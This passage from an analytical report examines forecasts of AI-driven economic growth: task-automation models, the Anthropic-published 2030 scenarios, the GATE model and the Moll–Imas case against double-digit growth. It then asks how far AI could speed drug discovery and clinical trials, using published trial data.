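Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that automation could cause a burst of explosive growth even if some work always needs people. Under the formula in which freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, with σ = 1/3, perfectly automating tasks worth 90 percent of spending would make output 32 times as large. Growth would average 41 percent a year if this took ten years and 19 percent if it took 20. If tasks worth a quarter of spending were left to people, output would rise only eightfold, or 23 percent a year over a decade. Gains this large would need an enormous number of AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most about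 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the US labour force.

They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation found their report useful as a thought experiment but limited in method. The criticism is fair insofar as the models have only been fitted to economies that grew by a few percent a year. It applies equally to a model that extrapolates from the record since 1950 to a world where machines can do most jobs.

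### Robots, energy, land and regulation

Automating physical work, such as rewiring a house, takes robots as well as chips. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an advanced industrial robot cost around $100,000, but they leave open how much robots would add to the price of a machine worker. A robot running around the clock works about as many hours as four people, so it might cost $25,000 per worker it replaces. Adding $15,000 for computing gives the $40,000 row in the table, where growth is fast but well short of 30 percent. Cheaper robots would raise projected growth.

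Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. The blogger argues that robot software can now learn much as people do and mainly needs more computing and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. On this view, people stop being the weak link, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and growth reaches at least 30 percent by 2040. The least certain step is extending rapid progress on thinking tasks to physical ones. Moving a finger precisely is hard for a machine for different reasons than answering a question is, and robots have to be manufactured before they can work.

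Factories take time to build, which limits how fast an economy can grow. China's economy has grown about 10 percent a year for long periods and around 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double the 15 percent rate. But China was catching up with richer countries, so its record likely overstates how quickly a frontier economy could build new kinds of machines.

Energy and land limit how far growth can go more clearly than how fast it can start. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If energy and land use grew in proportion to output, then at 30 percent growth a year, built-up areas would cover all habitable land in 16 years and people would use all the sunlight in about 27. Practical limits would come sooner. If people could capture only 1 percent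 of the sunlight, growth could continue for about nine years at 30 percent a year, or 25 years at 10 percent.

Using energy and land more efficiently would delay these dates. Energy and land would also become more expensive as machines became cheap, so they would take a growing share of income, just as slowly improving services do. Erdil and Besiroglu think resource limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether, but they expect these limits to stop output from rising eventually. A long projection with double-digit growth should therefore include the amount of energy and land it requires.

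Governments could slow growth by restricting large training runs, limiting the data companies can use, or requiring human involvement in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that such rules would hold for decades, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be huge. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite attempts at control. They also cite Britain's ban on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, which smugglers evaded until its repeal in the 1840s.

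The British example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about rules on domestic use, which a government can enforce through licences, courts and insurers. In the model, a law that requires a human doctor has the same effect as a task that no machine can do. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that if people have to supervise unreliable AI, supervision becomes a task that only people do.

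Still, this requirement leaves room for a lot of growth. If people keep 5 percent of all tasks, those tasks might now take about 15 percent of spending, because human work costs more than machine work. At σ = 0.3, perfect automation of everything else would then raise output 15-fold if the freed inputs moved to the remaining tasks, and 2.3-fold if they didn't. The 15-fold gain would mean growth of about 14 percent a year if it took 20 years, or 7 percent if it took 40. How fast the gain arrives matters more here than the eventual limit, and the last tasks to be automated add the most, because each removes one of the few remaining bottlenecks.

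### Broad automation or faster research?

AI could raise output both by doing ordinary work and by doing research, but each research task adds much more than an average task elsewhere. Research spending is only about 3.5 percent of US GDP, yet doubling research input would eventually raise TFP by 25 percent with a return of 0.32. Perfectly automating ordinary work worth the same 3.5 percent of output would raise output by about 5 percent at σ = 0.3, even after the freed workers moved to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar result for chip research.

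Ordinary work makes up for this by being a larger part of the economy. Perfect automation of a third of output raises output by 78 percent at σ = 0.3, before any extra investment. If AI did half of researchers' present tasks and all machine work became perfect, the tasks that still limit progress would account for only a third of today's research spending. Research would then speed up ninefold at σ = 0.5, and TFP would eventually double. The two effects are about the same size, but the gain from broad automation arrives as soon as firms adopt it and workers move to other tasks, while about half the gain from faster research arrives in the first decade and the rest takes much longer.

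Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could be very fast without any new ideas, but accept that this would be much harder if AI didn't speed up research. More machine workers can give everyone what rich people already have, such as a larger home and more personal services, but treating a disease that has no cure requires a discovery. History doesn't settle the matter, because Jones and Tonetti attribute past growth to the use of better machines on more tasks, which required both research and adoption.

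For projections over the next 10 or 20 years, broad automation probably deserves more weight than faster research, because its gains don't have to wait for the slow part of the research response. Over 50 years the two are hard to separate, since research determines which tasks machines can take over. A forecaster who includes both should avoid counting the same gain twice, because the usual 2 percent baseline already includes decades of automation. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would take over about 29 percent of people's remaining tasks in 20 years, so only automation beyond that should be added to the baseline.

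## Putting dates and numbers on the growth path

The gains calculated so far depend on which tasks AI takes over. To date these gains, forecasters also have to estimate how much of that work AI will do each year, and most begin with a single multiplication.

### A forecast in one line

The rule that valued a small improvement in a laboratory's machines, the saving multiplied by the cost share, also works for the whole economy. Economists call it Hulten's theorem. For AI it becomes

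TFP gain = labour share × share of people's tasks that AI can affect × how often people use it for them × saving per use

The calculation includes the labour share because AI saves on work that people do, and their pay is only about 60 percent of income. In Korinek and colleagues' example for 2030, AI can affect 30 percent of people's tasks, people use it for those tasks 40 percent of the time, and each use cuts the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or 36 percent. The gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, so TFP ends up about 3 percent higher. For a given cost saving, the result is the same whether AI automates the task or augments the worker.

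The timing depends on how quickly people adopt AI. AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth if people take four years to reach that level of use, and 0.3 if they take ten. This is a one-time rise in the level of TFP, and the extra growth ends when adoption does, so a yearly figure means little without the number of years it lasts.

### A tenfold disagreement from one formula

Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in 2024 with their own reading of the evidence, and their estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24 points, with a median of 0.68. They worked with ranges, so the last column below shows one combination of inputs that gives their median.

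| Input | Acemoglu | A combination that gives Aghion and Bunel's median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study that estimated how many computer-vision tasks would be worth automating. Aghion and Bunel object that computing keeps getting cheaper, so more tasks will become worth automating. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of results from two experiments. AI saved writers 40 percent of their time in one and made customer-support staff 14 percent more productive in the other.

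Both experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, which could do far less than current ones, so Acemoglu's inputs for what AI can do and how much it saves now look too low. Adoption is harder to judge because it depends on firms as much as on AI. Neither estimate includes the effect of AI on research.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the same multiplication to project a path for the US economy. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published their working paper in September 2026. An AI company benefits when people expect AI to transform the economy, so the inputs deserve scrutiny. The paper lists every input with its source and attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and its modest case is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu and Ben Moll commented on an early draft, though Anthropic didn't ask reviewers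 to endorse the conclusions.

Five inputs describe AI in each scenario.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per use | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that automates the task | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
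| New tasks for people per task automated | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives AI's share of people's work, which is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and 4, 12 or 30 percent at the start of 2030. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude at work, and the economists counted AI assistance at half weight, so it is probably too low. They based the 10 percent on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The 2030 values are assumptions.

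| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Even in the substantial scenario, growth is faster than the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the 1990s technology boom. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income also falls from 60 to 45 percent and unemployment rises to 12 percent.

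The paper measures growth in logarithms, so a rate of 15.4 percent means that GDP rises by 16.6 percent in a year. At that rate GDP doubles in 4.5 years, the doubling time Anthropic gives.

Each scenario follows S-shaped curves for what AI can do and how often people use it. The curves start from the same point in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of people's work rises from 17 to 30 percent during 2029. The economists stop at 2030, but extending their curves shows the share rising by only 9 points in 2031 and 5 in 2032, because little office work would be left to take over. The 15 percent growth rate therefore applies to the steepest part of adoption, and extending it through the 2030s would require a source of further gains.

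### Where the extra output comes from

GDP rises much more than TFP in these scenarios because automated work needs machines. In the extreme scenario, extra capital accounts for about three quarters of the gain in output, before subtracting the output lost to unemployment.

The amount of capital is the least plausible part of the scenario. Without AI, the model's economy owns capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP. Adding 56 percent to that would cost about two years of GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take roughly half of GDP a year, on top of the quarter that the economy already invests. The substantial scenario would need about an extra 14 percent of GDP a year, and the modest one about 2 percent. The model has only one kind of capital, at a constant price, so falling chip prices could reduce these sums.

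The model assumes that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what owners can charge for its use, and leaves out decisions about saving. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that past saving would imply a weaker response over five years. They justify the assumption by noting that AI mostly needs computing, which companies finance in a world market and can build in a year or two. If capital responded only a third as strongly, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher in 2030 instead of 32 percent. If capital were available without limit at an unchanged return, GDP would be 43 percent higher.

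### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up a third larger, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger. Korinek and colleagues call this surprising, but it results from how they model research. Research's share of GDP follows the same slowly rising path with or without AI, so AI raises research input only by the same percentage as GDP. If GDP is 5 percent higher, ideas grow at most 5 percent faster, which raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year.

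With a long-run return of 0.35, a 32 percent increase in research input would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent. But by the paper's figures, half of that gain takes about 14 years to arrive, and most of the extra research in this scenario happens after 2027.

The result would be very different if AI multiplied research input directly. If research input jumped to ten times its old path at the start of 2028 and stayed there, the stock of ideas would be 23 percent higher by 2030. That alone would raise TFP by about 13 percent, as much as everything else in the extreme scenario combined. But to produce that jump with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, AI would have to take over more than half of researchers' tasks and do them at almost no cost.

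The paper also leaves out feedback from ideas to AI. In its model, research makes people more productive at every task but doesn't automate any, so the accelerating loops that Korinek studied with Davidson and colleagues can't occur. The economists set AI's abilities by hand, and they note that those settings in effect already include the gains from AI improving itself. Anthropic therefore says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

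The scenarios also leave out robots and assume that AI affects only office, professional, sales and management work, which employs 62 percent of US workers. If robots spread through the other jobs as quickly as AI does in the extreme scenario, the simple formula would give a TFP gain of about 23 percent instead of 14.

For these reasons, 0.6 percent is best read as a lower bound on the effect of research. The GDP figures are not lower bounds, because the paper also leaves out financial crises, falls in demand and catastrophes, any of which could reduce output.

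### Letting a model work out the dates

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI released a model that does include feedback, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE (Erdil, Besiroglu, Potlogea, Ho and others). Users enter how much computing it would take to automate every task, rather than how much work AI will do in 2030, and the model calculates when the economy will reach that amount.

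In GATE, investment buys chips and pays for research to improve chips and software. These improvements let AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Diminishing returns to research slow this loop, and so does the cost of expanding investment quickly.

| | Korinek and colleagues | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI can do in each year | The user sets it | The model derives it from computing and software |
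| Investment | Rises with the return on capital | The model chooses the best path |
| Effect of research on AI | None | Better chips and software automate more tasks |
| Results | US economy to 2030 | World economy over decades |

A growth rate for effective computing turns a computing requirement into a date. Suppose that automating every task takes a million times as much effective computing as AI uses today. If effective computing grows tenfold a year, full automation arrives in 6 years. If it grows threefold a year, full automation takes nearly 13 years. If the requirement is actually 100 times larger, the date is only two years later in the fast case and about four years later in the slow one, so the date depends more on how fast computing grows than on the exact requirement.

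At its default settings, GATE produces growth well into double digits, and Korinek and colleagues list it among the studies most comparable to their extreme scenario. Its optimal investment in AI is also far higher than what companies were investing when Epoch released it. This gap probably reflects a difference in foresight rather than an enormous opportunity that investors were missing. By default, GATE's investors foresee the whole path, while real investors doubt whether more computing will automate the remaining tasks. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the loop works than for predicting dates.

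### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (September 2026) set out the opposing view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the essay that OODA Loop's brief covered. They think an explosion in what AI can do has already begun. They accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, because automation removes labour as the bottleneck. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but insist that this isn't a forecast.

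The baseline starts with an estimate of how much richer people will be in 15 years and derives the growth rate from it. Being twice as rich by then takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten.

The bottleneck formula gives a similar figure. Perfectly automating a third of output, with σ at 0.3 and half the freed inputs moving to other work, raises output by 49 percent. If that takes 15 years, it adds 2.7 points a year to the usual 2 percent growth. Reaching 10 percent a year for 15 years this way would require perfectly automating tasks worth about 55 percent of output, even if all the freed inputs moved to other work. Office work accounts for only about 37 percent of output, so growth that fast would also need robots, unless extra investment or faster research made up the difference.

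Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time. The first is fast automation across the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, for example, AI's share of people's work has to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years.

Projected growth also depends on people continuing to spend heavily on whatever AI automates. That condition fails if, as Baumol's cost disease would suggest, they spend their extra income on things AI can't fully produce, such as personal care, messy physical jobs or scarce land.

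Firms have to invest enough to produce the output, and someone has to buy it. Investing an extra half of GDP each year would be extraordinary, and firms may hesitate to build so much while many of their customers are losing their jobs.

The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value. The objection that they will is the weakest of the five objections to fast growth. An attack that cost 5 percent of GDP would do more damage than the 2008–09 recession, but it would only reduce a year's growth from 15 percent to about 10 percent, unless it also stopped companies from using AI.

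The last assumption is that automated research makes technology improve explosively. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. The post contrasts this with METR's guess, in a report on Anthropic, that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration there. Both can be true, since AI can speed up research while the research gets harder.

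### How strong is the case?

Double-digit growth doesn't require all five assumptions. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no help from research, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, cheap machine workers produce 30 percent growth with no new ideas. An economy could therefore have a few years of double-digit growth even if the fifth assumption fails.

The assumptions also tend to hold or fail together. If they were independent and each had a 72 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 20 percent. But AI good enough to automate research would probably automate other work quickly too, and high profits from that work would attract investment. The chance of all five holding would then be higher than 20 percent.

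Intuition about how much growth is plausible is also an unreliable guide. China grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, which made its economy roughly 17 times larger, and few people would have guessed that in advance. Besiroglu points to such cases of catch-up growth in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* and argues that accelerations on this scale are something of a historical norm, since growth also sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. These examples show that growth can accelerate, but they give less support to a short timetable because the earlier accelerations took generations or longer.

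The most direct challenge is to the timing. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match people at physical work by about 2030. If they did, the 55 percent threshold would no longer be a barrier, and Moll and Imas's baseline would be too low. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. That fits this dispute, since Moll and Imas also expect a capabilities explosion.

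Moll has bet on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). His side loses if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person has risen at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. Measuring from the peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Others made similar bets, bringing the totals to $240,000 against $60,000. Imas is not part of the bet.

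At odds of 4 to 1, each side breaks even if the chance is 20 percent, so the bet commits Moll only to a chance below that, a much weaker claim than the essay's "extremely unlikely". The bet also has a higher threshold and an earlier deadline than the essay. Growth of 12 percent in 2032, or of 20 percent in 2036, would contradict the essay, but Moll would still win. In the extreme scenario, he would lose as soon as the figures for early 2030 came out.

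Annual growth of 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable central path for the next 10 to 15 years if AI automates most office work and firms keep adopting it. Economic theory doesn't rule out faster growth, so a forecaster should also run a case with several years above 10 percent and state how much investment and how many robots it would require.

### Tracing a headline figure to its inputs

| Headline figure | What it measures | Inputs that produce it |
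|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points a year, Acemoglu | Extra TFP growth over ten years | AI does 4.6% of tasks and saves 27% of the labour |
| 0.7 points a year, Aghion and Bunel | Extra TFP growth over ten years | For example, AI does 30% of tasks and saves 40% of the labour |
| 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%, Korinek and colleagues | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of people's work, and capital rises by 2%, 14% or 56% |
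| 15% a year, Korinek and colleagues | US growth during 2029 only | AI's share of people's work rises from 17% to 30% in that year |
| 4–5% a year, Moll and Imas | Growth over the next 10 to 15 years | A judgement that doubling income in 15 years is already a lot |
| 13% a year, Charles Jones | Growth 20 years after machines speed up | All machines improve as fast as computers do, with σ at 0.3 |
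| 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth before machines wear out | A machine worker costs $15,000 and the economy invests 20% of output |

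## Working out what faster research could do for health

Research can improve health as well as raise incomes. Conversable Economist suggests that extra decades of healthy life could matter more to well-being than AI's effect on economic growth. To include health in a projection, a forecaster has to estimate how many new treatments faster research would produce, when they would reach patients, and how much longer people would live as a result.

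### The case for a compressed century

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years starts from his guess that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a method of editing genes. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used this way. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so Amodei concludes that talent limits the pace. If so, many very able AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

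The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because it was chosen with its success already known. A biologist in 1990 could have followed up thousands of bacterial oddities, and nobody knew which one would matter. AI may still be good at this kind of search. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's model Claude has found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism.

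The essay's forecasts include preventing nearly all infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. They cover the 5 to 10 years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Amodei lists several limits on progress, including slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of the body, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as rules for clinical trials. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, such as cell experiments that replace some animal tests.

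Amodei's later statements are mixed. In July 2026 he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In an August post quoted by Willison (2026), he called the promise that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people think is deceptive. The same month, Fortune (2026) quoted him accepting the criticism that AI companies hadn't delivered on their big promises. But *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he told investors in Anthropic's share sale that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called that timetable impossible.

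The deadline has hardly changed, since the 2024 essay already gave 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timetable. But the essay included the caveats that some rare cancers might persist and that existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse. The statement to investors leaves out both. A company selling shares has a reason to omit them, so the 2024 version is the better one to test.

### How a treatment reaches patients

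Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Researchers then look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. The remaining stages are three phases of trials in people, a regulator's review, and uptake by doctors and patients. The trial figures in the table come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The duration of the first stage comes from *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026).

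| Stage | What it settles | Duration | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate molecule | Which compound to develop | 3–4 years | |
| Phase 1, 20–100 people | Safety and dose | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| Phase 3, 300–3,000 patients | Whether it beats the alternative | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

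Multiplying the three shares suggests that about 6 percent of the drugs that enter trials get through them. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* puts overall success at about 10 percent and cites a Phase 3 success rate of 57.8 percent, twice the FDA's figure. The 10 percent figure is more common, but at either rate, companies pay for many failures for each approved drug.

Trials also take longer than their phases alone suggest. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to the data company IQVIA (2026), as reported by Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA blames slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials. The full process can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Most of that money goes on trials and the failures within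 them, according to ProMarket.

Uptake is often the easiest stage. Amodei points out that patients generally get new medicines once regulators approve them, while many other technologies that work run into social obstacles.

### What faster discovery changes

Suppose a treatment takes 12 years to develop, with five for discovery and animal tests, six for trials and one for review. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, that stage takes half a year and the total falls to 7.5 years, so the whole process is 1.6 times as fast. Even if the first stage took no time, the process would still take seven years. If trials take ten years, as IQVIA's median suggests, the same speed-up cuts the total from 16 years to 11.5. Benjamin Jones finds a similar limit in a model that measures research in spending instead of time.

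Faster discovery may only temporarily raise the number of new treatments per year. Suppose 20 candidates enter trials each year and 10 percent succeed, so patients get two new treatments a year. When discovery speeds up, the candidates already in laboratories reach trials early, and about seven years later patients get a burst of nine extra treatments (4.5 years' worth). The rate then returns to two a year, because still only 20 candidates enter trials each year and 10 percent of them succeed.

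| Change | Candidates entering trials per year | Success rate | New treatments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 20 | 10% | 2, plus nine once |
| Discovery ten times as fast, and ten times as many candidates | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Discovery ten times as fast, and candidates twice as likely to work | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Sending ten times as many drug candidates into trials would take about ten times as many patients, hospitals and dollars. Researchers also tend to pursue the most promising targets first, so the extra candidates would probably fail more often. Finding candidates that are more likely to succeed is a cheaper way to get more new treatments.

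The length of the process also limits how often researchers can learn from a failure. With a 7.5-year process, researchers can complete one attempt in a decade, and anything they start after the first two and a half years won't finish in time. If the process took two years, they could make five attempts one after another. Amodei's forecast assumes "a few tries", so it depends on short trials as well as fast discovery.

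Presenting a speed-up in discovery as a speed-up in cures is the same mistake as treating one fast task as the whole field. A forecast probably contains this mistake if it gives the time from drug target to drug candidate without mentioning trials, or if it treats a shorter wait for treatments as more treatments every year. AlphaFold predicted the shape of every protein in the human body in 2021, as the AI publication Transformer notes, but five years later no AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval.

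### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Whether AI improves the flow of treatments therefore depends largely on whether its candidates succeed more often. Jayatunga and colleagues examined 75 drugs that companies built around AI had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their results. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs (87 percent) succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. With only ten results, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

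Later figures are similar. Roland's (2026) *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* reports a 75 percent Phase 1 success rate for small companies' AI-enabled programmes over the latest three years. In Phase 2 these programmes did about as well as other small companies' programmes, and too few had reached Phase 3 to analyse. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase 2 success rate of 45 percent for AI companies, compared with 29 percent for the industry, but describes the data as limited. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that an earlier comparison, of 40 percent with the same 29 percent, was based on 10 completed trials.

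*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. The results so far suggest that AI makes better molecules but doesn't yet pick better targets.

Even the Phase 1 advantage may have causes other than AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies also apply the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supply much of the data themselves.

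If the Phase 1 advantage is real, it could produce many more successful drugs. Suppose 100 ordinary candidates enter trials. If 50 percent pass Phase 1, 40 percent of those pass Phase 2 and 58 percent of those pass Phase 3, about 12 succeed. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 87 percent would increase that to about 20 if the later rates hold, but companies would have to run 87 Phase 2 trials instead of 50. Doubling the Phase 2 rate instead would yield about 23 successes from the original 50 Phase 2 trials, so choosing better targets matters more than designing better molecules.

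Three drugs are furthest along.

| Drug and condition | What AI did | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, for a lung-scarring disease | Found the target and designed the molecule | In Phase 2a, lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results, around October 2029 |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds | In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
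| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Improved an antibody | None yet from its two Phase 3 trials, of 786 people each | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is the purest test of AI discovery. The company took 18 months to go from choosing a target to choosing a molecule, about half the usual time. The Phase 2a trial lasted only 12 weeks, and its 71 patients received either a placebo or one of several doses. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo. An improvement in so small a trial can easily shrink in a larger one. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico nevertheless skipped the usual larger Phase 2 trial in China and went straight to Phase 3.

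In the Phase 3 trial, about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take either the drug or a placebo for a year. The first patient took a dose in September 2026, and the results should take about three years, longer than the time Insilico saved on discovery.

Zasocitinib has much stronger results but is a less clear example of AI discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its target was already known. Nimbus's head of research rejects calling it the "first AI-approved drug".

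Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify the target for its drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, and BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after disappointing results from its lead drug, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Most drugs fail, so a few failures are weak evidence about the method, but they show that AI hasn't removed the main risk.

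As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. China's regulator has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 pill that researchers at Westlake University developed with AI's help. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, a chemical screening method narrowed 49 billion compounds to just over 100, and an AI model then cut those to nine within days. Six of the nine worked well in tests. The team took three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing trials. That is quick, but mild COVID-19 is unusually easy to study because patients recover within days or weeks.

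### Can trials go faster?

Better drug candidates also have to make up for a long decline in the number of drugs developed per dollar of research. The cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years, according to OpenAI, so a dollar buys about a tenth as many drugs as it did 30 years earlier. The rise from 12 to 20 successes in the example would offset about seven years of that trend, before counting the cost of the extra trials.

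In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. He argued in his 2024 essay that most trials are large because most new drugs barely work, and that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of survival. An excellent drug shows its effect sooner, he reasoned, citing the COVID-19 vaccines, which were approved in nine months.

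The statistics support part of this argument. A trial that compares two equal groups has to run until enough patients have had a fracture, a heart attack or whatever else the drug is supposed to prevent. If the drug prevents a fifth of these events, a standard trial needs about 840 of them to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the drug prevents half of them, the trial needs about 90.

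Even an excellent drug has to be checked for harm. If none of 300 patients has a particular severe side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients, and ruling out harm that appears after five years means following patients for at least that long.

Teslo, a geneticist who works on trial reform, replies to Amodei that a drug likely to succeed can still be slow to test. Her best example is osteoporosis, bone loss that leads to fractures in old age. Researchers have an excellent rat model of the disease, and 83.7 percent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because fractures are rare and a Phase 3 trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. The case shows that good candidates alone don't attract investment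 when trials are slow, though a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller trial.

Several proposals would speed up trials. Regulators could accept more surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict a later benefit, such as bone density in place of fractures. But proving that a measurement is reliable takes time too, and the effort to qualify bone density took 12 years. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. AI can also help match patients to trials, choose sites and write reports. Anthropic's founders say their AI cuts the time needed to write trial reports from months to minutes.

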